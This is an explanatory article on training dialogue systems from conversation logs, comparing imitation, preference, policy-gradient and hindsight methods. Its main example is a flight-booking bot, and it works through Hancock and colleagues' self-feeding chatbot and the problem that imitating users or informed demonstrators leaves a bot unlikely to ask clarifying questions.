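# Training dialogue systems to ask clarifying questions instead of imitating the user

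## How dialogue systems learn from conversations

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Jiwei Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), divides these systems into three types. Chit-chat systems talk with a person about any subject. Question-answering systems look up facts in a database or a text. Frame-based systems, which go back to 1977, carry out a task such as booking a flight. They do this by filling in a form with the traveller's name, destination and date, and the simplest of them ask a question from a fixed list for each blank.

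A dialogue system built on a language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece, does not need a form to fill in, but it also has no fixed list of questions to ask. When a traveller leaves out the date, the system asks for it only if training has made asking likely. A clarifying question is one the system asks to learn what the user wants before it answers or acts. Much of the training material comes from conversation logs, the stored records of exchanges between a system and its users.

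A user types "Book me a flight to Springfield", and the bot books a seat to Springfield, Illinois. The user replies "No, Missouri, and on Friday". This reply is a follow-up, the user's next message after a system response. The bot could learn many things from this exchange, and what it does learn depends almost entirely on how a trainer uses the follow-up.

### Responses as probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every possible next token a probability given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

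$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the context (the conversation so far), $y$ is the response and $n$ is the number of tokens in the response. The model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability in a given context. It is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers).

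A real policy spreads its probability over an enormous number of responses. To follow each training method by hand, suppose instead that the policy has only three possible responses to the Springfield request, with invented probabilities: 0.7 for booking Illinois, 0.2 for booking Missouri for Friday, and 0.1 for asking "Which Springfield, and what day?"

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of example turns. For each example, it computes a loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.61 when the example turn is a Missouri booking and 0.36 when it is an Illinois booking, because the policy already gives the Illinois booking a higher probability. Each step makes the example turn more probable, and since probabilities sum to one, the total probability of all other responses falls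 by the same amount. Fine-tuning is imitation-based training when the example turns are ones that a person actually produced in the same context.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, the model's initial training on a large body of text. Fine-tuning takes smaller steps, though. The developers of the open model OLMo 2, for example, cut the peak learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining to $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in fine-tuning. Masking matters more for conversation logs. The trainer leaves the user's tokens out of the loss, so the model conditions on them but learns to imitate only the assistant. In a conversation with several turns, the trainer may count every assistant turn or only the last one.

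The training loss does not measure the quality of a turn, so a common turn affects the parameters more often than a rare one, whether or not it helped anybody. In Li's dissertation, a model trained on 20 million message-response pairs from film subtitles received the input "what is your name?" and ranked "I don't know" above every actual name, with an average log-probability of −0.91 against −1.55 for "My name is Robert". Li attributes this to dull replies being frequent and similar to one another, while informative replies all differ. Likewise, if the people in a booking bot's training log nearly always booked without asking questions, the bot will too.

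### Preference pairs and DPO

A preference pair consists of one context, two responses to it, and a label for the better one. The older way to use these pairs is to fit a reward model, a network that gives each response $y$ to a context $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and then train the policy towards high scores. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and equal scores give a probability of one half.

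Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, dispenses with the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the policy that earns the most reward while paying a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for straying from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That policy has a known form: it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Turning the equation round gives the reward in terms of the policy, plus a normalising constant that sums over all possible responses and is very expensive to estimate. But the constant depends only on the context, both responses in a pair share the context, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their scores. So the constant cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

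$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the probability of a response under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the other response down. It pushes harder on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly relative to the reference model. At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair gets a weight of one half. A pair's weight shrinks as the policy learns to separate its two responses. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

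In the Springfield example, the obvious preference pair ranks a Friday booking to Missouri above the Illinois booking. The log does not contain the better response, so someone has to create it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model to revise its first response using the user's follow-up, then treats the revision as the preferred response. Both responses in the Springfield pair are bookings, so the loss does not directly make asking a question more or less likely. A trainer who wants the bot to ask has to include a clarifying question in the pair.

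### Policy gradients and the baseline

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning needs no second response, only a score for the one that the system produced. The trainer samples a response from the policy, obtains a numerical reward $r$, and changes the parameters along

$$\nabla J \approx (r - b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $b$ is a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect in this context. This is the REINFORCE rule, in the form that Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) used in *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* to train a question-answering bot. A response that beats the baseline becomes more probable and one that falls short becomes less so.

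Suppose the correct Missouri booking earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0. If the bot samples the Illinois booking without a baseline, the update is multiplied by zero and the bot learns nothing from its mistake. The expected reward under the example policy is 0.2, so subtracting a baseline of $b = 0.2$ changes the factor to −0.2, and the update lowers the probability of the Illinois booking. When the bot samples the Missouri booking, the factor is 0.8 instead of 1. The baseline doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities always sum to one, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over all responses is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. It does reduce the noise from one sample to the next.

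Unlike reward-based imitation, which copies the system's rewarded answers and discards the rest, this rule also learns from failures. This makes it more important to know what a reward of 0 means. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, a 0 could mean either a wrong answer or just a missing reward, and real logs have the same ambiguity whenever a user leaves without replying.

DPO and policy gradients are both reward-based training in the broad sense, because they raise the probability of the system's own turns according to a score or a preference label. Under the scoring above, the clarifying question also scores 0 because it doesn't book anything. It can score higher only if the reward also counts what happens after the user answers.

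### KL divergence

Several of these methods need a measure of how far apart two policies are. The standard one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses it to penalize the policy for differing from the reference model, which keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

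*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) adds the user's follow-up to the prompt, labelled as a future message, and recomputes the same model's response probabilities. The model with this added context is called the hindsight policy. Training then reduces the KL divergence from the ordinary policy to the hindsight policy, token by token, so that the model moves towards the response it would have given if it had seen the follow-up first.

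Suppose that with "No, Missouri, and on Friday" in its input, the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to booking Illinois, 0.90 to booking Missouri and 0.05 to asking. The divergence from the ordinary policy to this one is about 1.62, and the divergence in the other direction is about 1.19. The probability of booking Illinois falls and that of booking Missouri rises, as desired. But the probability of asking also falls, from 0.1 to 0.05, because the input already contains the answer. These numbers are made up, but a fall in the probability of asking seems hard to avoid whenever the follow-up supplies the missing fact.

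### Four uses of one reply

A trainer can fine-tune a bot to copy a user's correction, such as "No, Missouri, and on Friday." The context is then the user's request plus the bot's booking, and the target is the correction. This training makes the bot more likely to respond to a booking confirmation by correcting it, which is the user's role.

Developers can instead treat the "No" as a low reward for the Illinois booking. Training with policy gradients or a preference pair then makes that booking less likely. But a single score leaves out the rest of the message, so the reward would have been the same if the user had wanted Massachusetts on Tuesday.

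A textual critique is a message in ordinary language that explains what was wrong with a response or what should have been said, such as a user's reply giving the right state and day after the system got them wrong. Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, built dialogues around this kind of correction. In one, a bot answers "bedroom" when asked where Mary is, and the teacher replies "No, the answer is kitchen". Weston observes that a learner able to use the correction has as much supervision as one that copies an expert, and far more than one that is told only whether it was right or wrong.

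Finally, the user's reply is evidence that the bot should have asked a clarifying question, because it supplies the state and day missing from the original request. The training target is now "Which Springfield, and what day?", which does not appear in the log.

The critique and the case for asking are easy to confuse, but a system learns different things from them. Missouri was the right answer for this user, but the next person to type the same six words may want Illinois, and a bot that has learned only the correction will get that booking wrong. Asking which state the user means works for everyone who sends that request, which no single booking does, but it adds a turn. One reply isn't enough to determine whether the extra turn is worthwhile, because it doesn't show how often other users mean Missouri.

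### Symmetric and asymmetric roles

Copying the user makes sense when the two speakers have symmetric roles, although it sounds absurd in the flight example. Roles are symmetric when both speakers do the same job in the conversation, so that a good turn by one would also be a good turn by the other. In PersonaChat, a dataset of small talk, two crowdworkers chat to get to know each other. If one asks "Do you have any pets?", the other could just as well have asked it, and so could a bot replacing either of them.

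Roles are asymmetric when the speakers do different jobs and know different things. The Springfield user knows the destination and the day but needs the bot, which doesn't know the destination, to issue a ticket. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) trained a chatbot on its users' turns, arguing that small talk is symmetric. They called it "unclear" whether such turns would help in an asymmetric setting, but they expected explicit feedback to remain usable.

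The difference between the user and assistant roles can be measured in today's assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a base model to simulate users, training it on the user's side of 343,951 logged conversations with ChatGPT. On user messages from a separate collection, this model had a perplexity of 7.42, compared with 36.29 for the assistant version of the same base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower values mean better prediction. Predicting users and serving them are evidently different skills, at least for models of this size (8 billion parameters).

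### From 2016 to current assistants

Comparisons of these signals go back to work at Facebook AI Research between 2016 and 2019. Weston trained one network architecture on the same dialogues by imitation, by imitation of rewarded answers only, and by forward prediction, in which the model learns to predict the teacher's reply. Li and colleagues added human teachers and updated the bot as it conversed. In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, the same five researchers (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) let a bot ask questions where it would otherwise have guessed. Hancock and colleagues' chatbot followed in 2019.

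Developers of large language model assistants now face the same choices with much larger logs. Jin and colleagues used a model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Praise made up 1.25% of the messages. In another 26.51%, users tried again by refining the request, clarifying it or commenting on the response. This category would include a reply like "No, Missouri, and on Friday".

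## Imitating satisfied users and questioning dissatisfied ones

Copying the user works most clearly in the small-talk bot that Hancock and colleagues built in 2019. They called it the self-feeding chatbot because it collects training examples from its own conversations. It copies what users say when they seem satisfied, but if they seem dissatisfied, it asks them what it should have said and trains on the answer.

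The bot asks that question after it has replied, so it isn't a clarifying question. In the Springfield example, this bot would book Springfield, Illinois, receive the complaint and only then ask. But the bot still has to decide during a conversation whether to ask something. The design also draws imitated turns and textual critiques from the same conversations, so their value can be compared directly.

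### The cycle

The bot trains on three tasks. The dialogue task is to choose the next reply. The satisfaction task is to predict how satisfied the other speaker is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The feedback task is to predict what the user will answer when the bot asks what it should have said.

The first two tasks, dialogue and satisfaction, need some labelled data before deployment. For dialogue, Hancock and colleagues used PersonaChat. For satisfaction, they had crowdworkers chat with an early version of the bot and rate each of its responses from 1 to 5. They counted a 1 as dissatisfied and a 3 or more as satisfied, discarded the 2s to keep the classes apart, and trained on 1,000 of the remaining examples.

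Once deployed, the bot computes a satisfaction score after every user message. If the score is above 0.5, it stores the message as an example to imitate and continues the conversation. When one crowdworker asked whether the bot travelled, it replied that it wanted to go to Paris and make clothes. The worker answered, "wow that's interesting. i've never been to paris". The bot continued the conversation, so under this rule the worker's answer is an example to imitate, and its context is the conversation up to and including the bot's reply.

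If the score is below 0.5, the bot apologises and asks a question such as "What should I have said instead?" Another worker asked the bot for its favourite drink, and it replied that it loved animals and worked at a zoo. The worker answered "wrong answer", which triggered the question, and then explained, "you should have said my favorite drink is either juice, coke or wine". The bot stored that sentence as feedback, thanked the worker and asked for a new topic.

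The context of an imitated turn ends with something the bot said, so the bot learns the turn by taking the user's side of the conversation. This is harmless only if the user and the bot have symmetric roles. The context of a feedback example leaves out the bot's mistake and ends with the user's question about drinks, which is where the bot has to speak.

From time to time the researchers retrain the bot on everything it has collected. Raising the threshold produces more feedback but interrupts more users. At a threshold of 0.5, the bot collected roughly one feedback example for every two turns to imitate.

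The bot does not write its replies. It ranks existing ones, using one network that turns the context $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ and another that turns a candidate reply $y$ into a vector $g(y)$. The score of a candidate is the dot product of the two vectors, and training raises the probability of the correct reply among a set of candidates $C$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(f(x) \cdot g(c))}$$

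During training, the wrong candidates are the correct replies to other examples in the same batch. The dialogue and feedback tasks share all their parameters, and a special token at the start of each feedback message distinguishes the two. The satisfaction task uses a separate network.

In deployment, the bot chooses each reply from a fixed list of 127,712 replies from PersonaChat. Even if it has learned to predict "you should have said my favorite drink is...", it cannot say it because the sentence is not on the list. The new examples only change which of the listed replies the bot picks.

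### What the new examples were worth

Hancock and colleagues had 131,438 human-human training examples from PersonaChat. From deployment, they used 60,000 user turns for the bot to imitate and 60,000 feedback replies. They measured how often the bot ranked the real human reply above 19 randomly chosen others, so guessing would be 5% accurate. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over 20 training runs, for different amounts of human-human data.

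| Examples added from deployment | 20k human-human | 40k | 60k | 131k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.3 | 36.2 | 39.1 | 44.7 |
| 60k imitated turns | 35.4 | 37.9 | 40.2 | 45.0 |
| 20k feedback replies | 35.0 | 38.9 | 41.1 | 45.4 |
| 60k feedback replies | 37.8 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| 60k of each | 39.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 |

With 20,000 human-human examples, adding both kinds of deployment data raised the bot's accuracy by 9.4 points, from 30.3 to 39.7, slightly more than the 39.1 it reached with 60,000 human-human examples and no deployment data. So 120,000 examples from the bot's own conversations raised accuracy about as much as 40,000 more from conversations between people, and they required no extra labelling. With all 131,000 human-human examples, the deployment data raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, from 44.7 to 46.3. Hancock and colleagues point out that the learning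 curve is very flat there, and that gaining a point of accuracy at this level would otherwise take tens of thousands more human-human examples.

The gains also held in a harder test with 10,000 candidate replies, though accuracy was low. The bot trained on 20,000 human-human examples ranked the right reply first 0.8% of the time without deployment data and 2.0% with it. For the bot trained on all the human-human data, the figures were 2.5% and 2.8%. Many of the other 9,999 replies may also be good answers, so these figures understate how often the bot replies sensibly.

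On average, 20,000 feedback replies helped about as much as 60,000 imitated turns, even though nearly half of the feedback would have made no sense as the bot's next line. In a random sample of 200 feedback replies, 53.0% were verbatim responses the bot could have used as written, like "my favorite food is pizza". Another 24.5% were suggestions, which wrap a usable reply in a phrase like "you could have said". Instructions, such as telling the bot to answer the question about having children, made up 14.5%. The remaining 8.0% offered several options, such as juice, coke or wine.

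Hancock and colleagues did not clean or sort these messages. They relied on the network being able to learn how a context relates to the feedback it attracts, whatever form the feedback takes. To rank the drinks message highly after a question about drinks, the network has to place the question near text about juice and wine, and the dialogue task uses the same context vector. The feedback task also seems easier than the dialogue task, since the bot that scored 46.3 on dialogue scored 68.4 on feedback.

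The other likely reason is that feedback responds to the current bot's mistakes, while imitated turns come from conversations that were already going well. An experiment on the timing of retraining supports this. Starting with 20,000 human-human examples, the researchers added either 40,000 feedback replies to a single version of the bot, or 20,000 to that version and 20,000 to a retrained one. Accuracy was 36.7 with the single version and 37.1 with retraining, a small but statistically significant difference. Imitated turns showed no such effect (35.4 against 35.3).

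### Two kinds of turn that hurt

The bot never trains on its own replies, even the ones in the log that users seemed to like. When Hancock and colleagues added 32,000 bot turns with a predicted satisfaction above 0.5 to 20,000 human-human examples, accuracy fell from 30.3 to 22.7. Without the filter, it fell to 19.3. Even with all 131,000 human-human examples, adding the filtered bot turns lowered accuracy from 44.7 to 40.4.

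A stricter filter didn't make the idea work. The researchers trained a classifier on more than 34,000 examples to pick out only excellent replies, those rated 5. At most 70% of the replies it selected were excellent, even when it had to find only a tenth of the excellent ones. They think good replies are hard to detect because they look like any normal turn between two people. Recognising one requires knowing what a sensible reply would be, which is what the bot is bad at. Bad replies are easier to detect because the complaints about them resemble one another.

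The second warning is that dissatisfied users' messages can be poor examples to imitate. "What are you talking about?" is a reasonable response to a bot that has just changed the subject to its pets, but it's a poor model for small talk. When Hancock and colleagues left such messages in the set of 60,000 imitated turns, accuracy fell by 1.2 points with 20,000 human-human examples and by 0.6 points with 131,000. In the second case, imitation had raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, so including the complaints more than cancelled the gain. Imitation helped here only because the bot first separated satisfied users from the rest.

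### Recognising a mistake from the reply

That separation depends on the satisfaction classifier. Hancock and colleagues compared the classifier with having the bot ask whenever it is unsure what to say. For each method they measured precision, the share of flagged turns that were real mistakes, and recall, the share of real mistakes it flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

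After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier had a precision, recall and F1 of 0.84. The best uncertainty method flagged a turn whenever the bot's confidence in its top reply fell below a threshold. Its F1 was 0.56, even though it used the bot's strongest dialogue model. It had a recall of 0.99 but a precision of 0.39 because it flagged almost every turn. About 38% of the test turns were mistakes, so flagging every turn would have given an F1 of about 0.55. When the researchers required a precision of at least 0.5, the uncertainty method found only 4% of the mistakes.

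One reason is that a bot can be uncertain in small talk without being likely to make a mistake. A person asked about seafood can say that they love it or that it's disgusting, so a bot that can't decide between these answers would be fine with either. A bot can also be confident and wrong. But the main reason is that the classifier's input includes the user's follow-up, and a reply like "that's not what i asked" leaves little doubt that the bot made a mistake. The uncertainty method has to work before the user has reacted.

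The classifier's advantage is therefore also a limitation, since it can trigger an apology after the bot books the wrong flight but not a clarifying question beforehand.

It also misses about one mistake in six (a recall of 0.84). Training on 40,000 examples raised precision to 0.96 but did not improve recall. In one logged conversation, a worker told the bot "that has nothing to do with what i said", and the bot went on to talk about straightening its hair, so under the storage rule the worker's complaint counts as a turn to imitate.

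*When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) later measured how much the follow-up contributes. On conversations with crowdworkers, a satisfaction classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and on bad replies) of about 75% without the follow-up and about 95% with it. But the crowdworkers had to explain what was wrong after every bad reply, and members of the public don't. On 923 bot replies from a public website, the same classifier reached only 56.6% without the follow-up and 59.7% with it, where guessing gives 50%. Shi and colleagues had not trained it on data from that site, which probably explains some of the drop. Still, most of the follow-up's value seems to depend on users saying clearly that they are unhappy.

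### How far the 2019 result reaches

The self-feeding chatbot was small even for its time, with one or two Transformer layers and a memory of two turns. Its users were crowdworkers told to talk as they would to someone they had just met. The chatbot chose its replies from a fixed list of human ones, so the experiments don't show what happens when a bot that writes its own text learns from user turns.

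The main measure was ranking accuracy on conversations between two people, which may not reflect whether anyone enjoys talking to the bot. In a later role-playing game from the same group at Facebook, a model with 622 million parameters did better than one with 90 million on automatic measures and made fewer mistakes, but players who met the larger model were about 3 percentage points less likely to continue to another round. Crowdworkers marked 5.3% of the larger model's turns as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% for the smaller model.

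That game also provides the best evidence that copying users works outside paid experiments. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) put a bot into a fantasy world where it and a human player each acted out a character, so their roles were symmetric. Over 13,000 people played for fun. The researchers trained the bot on the players' turns and redeployed it, and over three rounds its accuracy at picking a player's real reply out of 20 rose from 81.6% to 87.6%. On conversations between crowdworkers in the same fantasy setting, the gain was only 0.6 points. Much of the benefit evidently came from learning how these particular players talk. For example, they used the word "stab" 8.5 times as often as the crowdworkers did.

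A separate comparison also supported the warning about the bot's own turns. A model trained on the players' turns reached 86.1% accuracy, while one trained on the bot's turns reached 74.0%. The warning about poor user turns seems less general. Removing the episodes in which players scored worst for their acting slightly reduced the model's accuracy, from 87.1% to 86.7%. This result may not apply to dissatisfied users, though, because a player who acts badly is still playing the character, while a user who writes "what?" is no longer making small talk.

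### Feedback and imitation after 2019

The group, by then at Meta, moved from small talk to requests in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers asked a bot with internet access for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes. The bot could no longer learn directly by copying the workers' messages, because they made requests and it answered them, but the researchers could still train it to predict feedback. They used the 2019 method, including its special tokens, on a model of about 3 billion parameters that writes its own replies. The share of responses that workers judged good rose from 33.2% to 37.0%, and from 49.3% to 51.3% with a stronger base model.

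The feedback half of the method carried over to a generative model and an asymmetric setting, with modest gains. Training the first model on better replies that the workers wrote brought it to 40.3%. Combining corrections to individual steps, such as the search query, with good-or-bad labels brought it to 47.0%.

The gain from predicting feedback may also need a fair amount of data. Shi and colleagues applied it to the same base model with a 20% sample of the same training set, and scored the replies by word overlap with a reference reply (higher is better). Predicting feedback lowered the score from 14.7 to 12.6, whereas it raised the score from 14.7 to 15.6 in the full-data experiment. Sample size is the obvious difference, but neither experiment isolates it as the cause.

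*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which Meta put on a public website, also questions dissatisfied users, but it identifies them with a button instead of guessing at their satisfaction. A user who dislikes a message presses thumbs-down and picks a reason, after which the bot apologises and may ask what it could have done better. The drawback is that users rated only about 7% of the largest model's messages, up or down.

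The public also behaved differently from crowdworkers. In an early sample, judges rated 31% of users' messages as bad, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate. Some users deliberately give false feedback. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) simulated this for a classifier that separates safe from unsafe messages. Its error rate was 4% with honest labels, but 31% with standard training when half of the people supplying labels were trolls who reversed them. The 2019 results don't account for this, because Hancock and colleagues' users had no reason to sabotage the bot.

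In 2019, training on user turns had helped and training on filtered bot turns had done serious damage, but a later experiment with data from the website gave the opposite result. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 on different parts of the log. They scored its responses with a reward model that estimates whether people would call a response good. Adding every user turn as a target lowered the share of good responses from about 83% to 79.0%, while adding only the bot turns that the reward model rated as good raised it to 90.3%.

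Some of that rise is circular, because the researchers used the same reward model to choose the training turns and to grade the outcome. Training on the approved bot turns barely changed word overlap with expert-written replies (16.64 against 16.52), but also training the model away from the rejected turns raised the score to 17.48. The full-size model was also trained on both kinds of turns, and human judges rated 94.4% of its responses good, compared with 85.3% for the original BlenderBot 3.

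Two things had changed since 2019. The filter was better, because Xu and colleagues trained their reward model on nearly 23,000 crowdworker judgements along with user feedback and safety data. The bot also now wrote better messages than its users did. Judges rated 83.1% of its messages good, compared with 66.3% of the users'. Trolls don't fully explain the gap, because in ordinary conversations the figures were still 85.5% and 75.4%.

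The 2023 experiment doesn't directly test the self-feeding rule, because it copied all user turns, not just those of satisfied users. But the rule assumes that a satisfied user's next message is better small talk than anything the bot would have said. That assumption was safe for a bot that answered a question about drinks by describing its job at the zoo, but it is much less safe for BlenderBot 3.

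## What goes wrong when the bot copies a user whose role differs

The only doubt about copying users in small talk was whether they wrote better messages than the bot. When the bot books flights, even a good user message can be a bad example, because the user and the bot have different roles. Fine-tuning on user turns makes the bot more likely to say what a user would say next. A traveller's next message is usually a request, a complaint or a fact that only the traveller knows, and none of these would help another traveller if the bot said it.

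### The training pairs in one booking

Suppose that after the correction in the Springfield conversation, the bot books a Friday flight to Missouri and the user writes "Great, and put me in an aisle seat". A naive extraction uses each user message as a target and everything before it as the context, which gives three pairs.

| Context | Target | What the bot would learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | "Book me a flight to Springfield" | To open a conversation by requesting a flight |
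| The request and the Illinois booking | "No, Missouri, and on Friday" | To object to a booking, and to name a state and a day |
| Everything up to the Missouri booking | "Great, and put me in an aisle seat" | To request a seat |

The second pair is probably the worst. Nothing in its context points to Missouri or Friday, so the bot can't learn to infer them. Trained on thousands of such pairs, it would learn which states and days travellers tend to name and would name them without knowing what this traveller wants.

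The self-feeding chatbot's satisfaction filter doesn't solve this. It would probably discard the second pair, because the user is unhappy, and keep the third, because the user is pleased. But training on the third pair would still teach the bot to respond like a customer who wants an aisle seat.

The extraction also leaves out the context that matters most, since the bare request for a flight to Springfield never appears with a target.

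### Has anyone tested it?

Hancock and colleagues were more cautious than the argument above. They called it "unclear" whether user turns would be useful when the roles differ, even as an auxiliary task, which trains the shared parameters although the bot never uses its output. They expected feedback to remain usable, but they tested neither point because all their experiments used small talk.

There is a reasonable case for the auxiliary task. Predicting that a user will reply "No, Missouri, and on Friday" requires detecting that the request left something open, which is useful for a bot. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) built a similar forecaster by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on WildChat conversations, with the user's messages kept in the loss. During training, special tokens marked what kind of message the user would send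 next, such as a correction. Given only an opening request, the forecaster scored 0.61 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, and GPT-4o-mini prompted with a few examples scored 0.51. So user turns carry some information about which requests will go wrong, though the request alone reveals little of it. Shaikh and colleagues used the model as a separate forecaster, not as the assistant, so their study doesn't show whether the extra task makes a better assistant.

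*Repairs in a Block World* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi, 2024) studies corrections much like the Springfield one. People told a robot which block to move and corrected it when it pointed at the wrong one. Vision-language models fine-tuned on these dialogues performed and generalised better when the loss targeted the relevant tokens. The choice of tokens evidently matters when the user and the bot have different roles. But these models only had to output the coordinates of a block or a location, so they could not start talking like a user.

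Training a model for the assistant's role seems to get in the way of learning the user's. When Naous and colleagues trained a user model starting from the 8-billion-parameter assistant, it reached a perplexity of 27.25 on unfamiliar users. When they started from the base model, it reached 14.92, even without a summary of the user's goal. People building assistants need the reverse experiment, training an assistant with and without user turns and then measuring how well it serves people. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this.

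### Copying only the assistant's side

The obvious repair is to mask the user's turns and train on the other half of the log. For this the trainer inserts speaker tokens, special tokens that mark who wrote each message. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning on open datasets, counts the loss only on tokens that come after an assistant marker and before the next user marker:

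$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

$t_j$ is the $j$-th token of the conversation, and the mask $m_j$ is 1 inside an assistant turn and 0 elsewhere. In the Springfield log, the first token with $m_j = 1$ is part of the booking. A booking bot's log also contains text that neither speaker wrote, such as results from an airline database. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) masks this kind of tool output as well.

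Speaker tokens help somewhat even when user tokens aren't masked. A model trained on both sides of the conversation learns two kinds of turn, and in deployment the software inserts the assistant marker before the model generates its reply. Without a separate user role, the model learns every target as something the bot should say. The self-feeding chatbot was trained this way, with user turns and human-human turns as examples of the same task. Shaikh and colleagues describe the general evidence on masking user tokens as mixed.

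After masking, the Springfield log still has two targets, the Illinois booking and the Missouri booking. The Illinois booking is the mistake that caused the trouble. Both targets are also the bot's own turns, and training on a bot's own turns did serious damage when Hancock and colleagues tried it. A builder would do better to find logs in which a person did the booking, but those may also contain few clarifying questions.

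### Demonstrators who did not need to ask

Imagine a travel agent who knows all her customers. Of those who request a flight to Springfield, 60% mean Illinois and 40% mean Missouri, and she always books the right one without asking. Let $\theta$ be the state the customer has in mind. The agent knows $\theta$, but the log doesn't record it, so a bot that imitates her perfectly learns an average over its possible values:

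$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{\theta} P(a \mid x, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $a$ is the response. The bot books Illinois with probability 0.6 and Missouri with probability 0.4. It asks a question with probability zero, because the agent never asked, whatever the value of $\theta$. If the bot samples its responses from this policy, it picks the right state $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. It would do better by always booking Illinois (60%), and better still by asking. These numbers are invented, but averaging over people who never ask always gives a question zero probability, however long the log is.

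Hidden knowledge causes a second problem, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls self-delusion. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has learned where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices lacks that knowledge, so it picks a box at random. But in its training data the chosen box always held the prize, so once it has picked a box it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, even though the true chance is one half.

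The model mistakenly treats its own choice as evidence. The expert's choice reveals where the prize is because the expert knew, but the model chooses without knowing. In the notation of causal inference, the model uses $P(\theta \mid a)$ when it should use $P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a))$. The "do" marks an action chosen without knowledge of $\theta$, so the action does not change the probabilities of $\theta$. After guessing Missouri, the booking bot would carry on as if the customer had wanted Missouri, perhaps by suggesting a hotel there, and would have even less reason to ask than before the guess.

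Ortega and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated gambling machine with five arms. The expert pulled the best arm 60% of the time, and a model imitated the expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm was best. In three runs, the model treated its own past choices as evidence of which arm was best, and it settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of them. In three other runs, it treated those choices as interventions and came to favour the best arm every time. These six runs only illustrate the argument, which doesn't depend on them.

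Ortega and colleagues (2021) propose letting the model act and then having the expert show what the right action would have been. This requires a live expert, because once the model departs from what the expert did in a stored log, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits. They considered training from logs alone an open problem. Even a live expert wouldn't supply the missing question here. A clarifying question has to be demonstrated by someone who lacks the same information as the bot, and the travel agent would still know the state. The bot would learn to guess, see the result and guess again.

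Imitation does little harm when the conversation reveals the hidden fact. If the customer types "Springfield, Missouri, on Friday", the agent knows nothing relevant that the bot doesn't. So imitation does the most harm on ambiguous requests, where a question would be most useful.

### How often people and models ask

Even people who lack the facts they need ask clarifying questions less often than one might expect. Shaikh and colleagues measured this in logs from WildChat, Bing Chat and MultiWOZ. In MultiWOZ, both speakers are people, and one plays the assistant in tasks such as booking.

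"Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding" reports that language models are a third as likely as humans to initiate clarification. But this compares human users, who clarified in 6% of their turns, with model assistants, who clarified in 2%. Users and assistants have different jobs, and a user who asks "What did you mean by that?" isn't showing the bot how to handle an ambiguous request. A fairer comparison is with the people who played assistants in MultiWOZ. They also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so copying them would leave the bot's rate about the same.

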